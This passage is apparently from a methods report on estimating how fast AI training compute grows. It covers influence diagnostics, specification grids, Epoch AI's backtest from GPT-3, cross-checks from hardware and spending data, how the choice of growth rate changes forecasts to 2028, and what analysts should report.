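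Leaving out one model at a time finds the points with the most influence on the slope. The analyst doesn't even need to refit the line. In the notation used earlier for the slope, removing model i lowers it by

(tᵢ − t̄) · eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) · Σ(t − t̄)²]

where eᵢ is the model's vertical distance above the original line and hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)² is its leverage. The formula assumes that the rest of the sample stays the same. Under a rank rule, removing a large model can let others in, so the analyst has to select the sample again before refitting.

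This test can miss outliers that come in pairs. Suppose eleven models, one a year, follow a slope of 0.6 OOMs a year, except that the last two are each 1.5 OOMs too high. The fitted slope is 0.72. Removing either high model alone lowers it only to 0.68 or 0.69, while removing both brings it back to 0.60. An analyst should therefore also refit the slope without each group of related models, such as all those from one developer or project.

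### Fitting every defensible combination

To build a specification grid, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, fits a line for every combination of options, and shows all the slopes. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed plotting the results in order of size, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) recommends calling this family of methods "multiverse analysis".

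Simonsohn and colleagues include an analysis only if it fits the theory, should be statistically valid, and doesn't merely duplicate another. They tried the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The original analysis had dropped the two deadliest storms, but dropping one or none would have been just as reasonable. Combining this choice with four others gave 1,728 analyses, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the same direction as the original claim, but only 37 of the analyses supported it individually.

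Their last step is a joint test of whether the results could have arisen if there were no effect. That test is of little use here because nobody doubts that training compute is growing. The range of slopes and the choices that drive it are more informative.

Epoch AI's 2024 results already contain a small grid of six fits, shown below. Each fit uses models that were among the ten largest when released, ends in May 2024, and gives the growth rate after a break in the trend.

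| Growth per year | Models ranked | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | What can change at the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | All | Kept | Slope |
| 4.2x | All | Removed | Slope |
| 4.4x | All | Kept | Slope and level |
| 4.8x | All | Removed | Slope and level |
| 5.0x | Language only | Not in the sample | Slope |
| 6.7x | Language only | Not in the sample | Slope and level |

Allowing the trend line to jump raises the estimated growth rate in all three pairs, by 0.06 to 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. That is about as much as removing the AlphaGo systems (0.04 to 0.10) or ranking only language models (0.08 to 0.14).

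The median of these six rates would be a poor best estimate, because the fits for language models describe a different population and their break comes in 2020, not 2018. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn against mixing analyses that measure different things. They also show that a few poor options can make most of a grid unsound. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations, and if only one option is justified in each choice, only one combination is sound. When it isn't clear whether the options are equivalent, they recommend treating the grid as exploratory.

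For training compute, notable models and frontier models therefore need separate grids. For example, an analyst could use Epoch AI's public database to build a frontier grid showing how fast the compute of the largest models has grown since about 2018.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Rank at release | Top 5, top 10 or top 20 |
| Game-playing systems | Keep all, or remove all before ranking |
| Compute estimates | Use all, or leave out those graded "speculative" |
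| First publication date | January 2018 or January 2020 |
| Last publication date | Date of the download, or one year earlier |

These options give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 fits. For each fit, the analyst ranks models across the whole history of the database before applying the date limits. A straight line should be adequate because the sample starts around the estimated date of the slowdown.

Some of the 48 combinations may not be defensible. For example, leaving out speculative estimates removes GPT-4, and combining that option with the top 5 and the shortest period might leave too few models for a useful fit. Short and colleagues note that options that are sound individually can be incompatible, and advise analysts to list the combinations they drop and explain why.

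To find out which choices matter, the analyst can compare the average slope under each option, then look for pairs of choices whose effects depend on each other. Each slope still needs its own bootstrap interval, because the spread of the 48 slopes is not a confidence interval. The fits share most of their models, so if 40 of the 48 gave more than 4x a year, that wouldn't mean there is about an 83% probability that growth is faster than 4x.

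Short and colleagues also advise registering the grid before running it. Registration offers limited protection here because anyone who works on compute trends has already seen the published plots. An analyst could still register the grid now and apply it to models released over the next year.

### Epoch AI's backtest

Another way to test a growth rate is to check whether it would have predicted the training compute of later models. Epoch AI did this by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and extending growth of 4x and 5x a year to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

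Those two rates came from data up to May 2024, which included both models they were supposed to predict. Epoch AI therefore also considered the rates from data up to June 2020, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The table shows training compute projected from GPT-3 at all four rates.

| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
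|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Growth of 4x to 5x a year fits both models well, but the rates available in 2020 fit much worse. Their predictions for December 2023 differ by a factor of 15, so Epoch AI's description of them as "reasonably consistent" with the two models seems generous. Someone forecasting the compute of the largest models would naturally have used the frontier rate, which overestimates Gemini Ultra's compute about fivefold. The slower rate for notable models gives a closer estimate, even though it describes a different population.

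The good fit at 4x to 5x also depends on starting from GPT-3. The next table applies the same rates to other starting points to predict GPT-4's compute, using Epoch AI's more recent compute figures.

| Starting point | Compute at the start (FLOP) | Prediction at 4x a year | Prediction at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model as of September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Largest model as of September 2019 | 8.7 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
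| AlphaStar, October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

AlphaStar is as good a starting point as GPT-3, but starting one month before AlphaStar gives predictions 8 to 18 times too low. Nobody in September 2019 could have known that the next two record-setting models would be better starting points.

The backtest is also closer to one test than two, because both predictions start from the same model and end only nine months apart. GPT-4's compute is uncertain too. The estimate is graded "speculative", and taken at face value, that grade is consistent with growth after GPT-3 of anywhere from 1.3x to 15x a year, although the evidence on GPT-4 may well be better than the grade implies.

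The backtest shows that 4x to 5x a year fairly describes growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, but it gives only weak evidence that the method can forecast. A stricter test would fix a rule for the starting point, such as the largest model on 1 January, and repeat the forecast from every year since 2016. It would also use a copy of the database from the time of each forecast, since later revisions can be very large, as with AlphaGo Zero. Even then, ten years contain only three three-year forecasts that don't overlap. Epoch AI's earlier projection for 2025, which was a genuine forecast rather than a backtest, was about one-sixth of the estimate for Grok 4.

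### A check from hardware

Hardware data provide a check on the growth rate that mostly avoids choosing a sample of models. A training run's compute is the product of the cluster's speed, the share of the cluster used, the training time and the utilisation, so multiplying the yearly growth factors of these four quantities gives the yearly growth factor of compute.

Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019. Training time has grown 1.4x a year, which together implies that training compute grows 3.5x a year if the other factors stay constant.

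Newer figures for the largest sites are higher. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, compares three systems for training frontier models: about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2022, about 100,000 H100 chips in 2024, and a site in Abilene, Texas, that was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Total speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year.

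| Measure of cluster growth | Period | Clusters alone | With 1.4x a year for training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers | Since 2019 | 2.5x | 3.5x |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3x | 4.6x |
| Three frontier training systems | 2022 to 2026 | 3.55x | 5.0x |

The growth rate in the last row is the closest to Epoch AI's 5x a year for frontier language models, but it is based on three hand-picked systems, one of which was still planned when the post appeared. The second row covers a short period and starts from a record-setting site, so it has the same weakness as measuring growth from AlphaGo Zero.

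The lower figure of 3.5x leaves out changes that could raise it. In its analysis of chips and training time, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, though only 22 models had the necessary data. Newer chips can also process less precise, 8-bit numbers at about twice their 16-bit speed. If training moved from 16-bit to 8-bit over five years, that would multiply the annual growth rate measured in 16-bit speed by up to 1.15.

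The share of the cluster used could matter more. If the largest training runs used a fifth of the largest cluster at first and all of it five years later, this would multiply annual growth by 1.4. Together with the rise in utilisation, it would raise the growth rate from 3.5x to about 5.3x a year. But a cluster's owner may divide it among smaller runs, experiments and running finished models, in which case its size overstates the largest run. A developer can also spread one run over several sites.

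The check also does not entirely remove the selection problem. The trend in training time comes from a sample of frontier models, and the list of supercomputers covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total capacity. Leading clusters, like frontier models, are selected by size.

Spending data give another rough comparison. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If each dollar buys about 1.4x as much compute as it did a year earlier, the compute they pay for grows about 5.6x a year at Anthropic and 4.2x at OpenAI. These totals include compute for serving customers and running experiments, so compute for the largest training runs could grow faster or slower.

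The hardware evidence can't distinguish growth of 3.7x a year from 5.3x, but it is stronger evidence against much higher rates. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024. For the largest runs to keep growing at that rate, clusters would have to grow almost 7x a year on top of the longer training times, and none of the measures above comes near that.

### What the choice costs a forecaster

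Epoch AI's 2024 analysis alone gives three growth rates that a forecaster could reasonably quote for the largest models. The table projects compute three years forward at each rate, starting from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025).

| Rule | Multiple per year | Growth over three years | Using the 90% interval | Compute in July 2028 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score above 0.76, since 2010 | 3.7x | 51x | 39x to 64x | 2.5 × 10^28 |
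| Top 10 since 2018, without the two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 74x | 47x to 118x | 3.7 × 10^28 |
| Top 10, since 2010 | 5.3x | 149x | 118x to 185x | 7.4 × 10^28 |

The highest forecast is almost three times the lowest. The ranges in the first and last rows don't overlap, so if a forecaster reported only one, that range would exclude the other rule's result.

The difference also affects budgets. If the price of a given amount of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, then at the slowest growth rate the largest run in 2028 would cost about 18 times as much as Grok 4, and at the fastest about 54 times as much.

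The rule for choosing models affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of the amount of compute. Training compute grows 100-fold in 3.5 years at 3.7x a year and in 2.8 years at 5.3x, a difference of about nine months. The choice of rule may therefore matter less for a policy that depends on when models will pass a threshold than for planning a data centre.

All three forecasts assume that growth continues at a steady rate. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that spending can't keep rising at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that growth would then fall to the 1.4x a year that comes from cheaper compute. At that rate, compute would grow less than threefold in three years. Extending any of the three fitted lines past such a slowdown would cause a much larger error than choosing the wrong line.

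### What to report

Readers can judge a growth rate, and other analysts can reproduce it, if the report states:

- the population the rate describes, the database it comes from and the date of the download
- every model the analyst excluded, by name, with the reason and the growth rate when it is put back
- each threshold, and whether the analyst set it before or after looking at the data
- how the analyst grouped models by domain, developer or country, and whether any ranking came before or after the grouping
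- the first and last publication dates, and how the analyst chose the date of any break
- the number of models in the fit, and on each side of any break
- the range of growth rates across all defensible rules, next to the bootstrap interval for the preferred one
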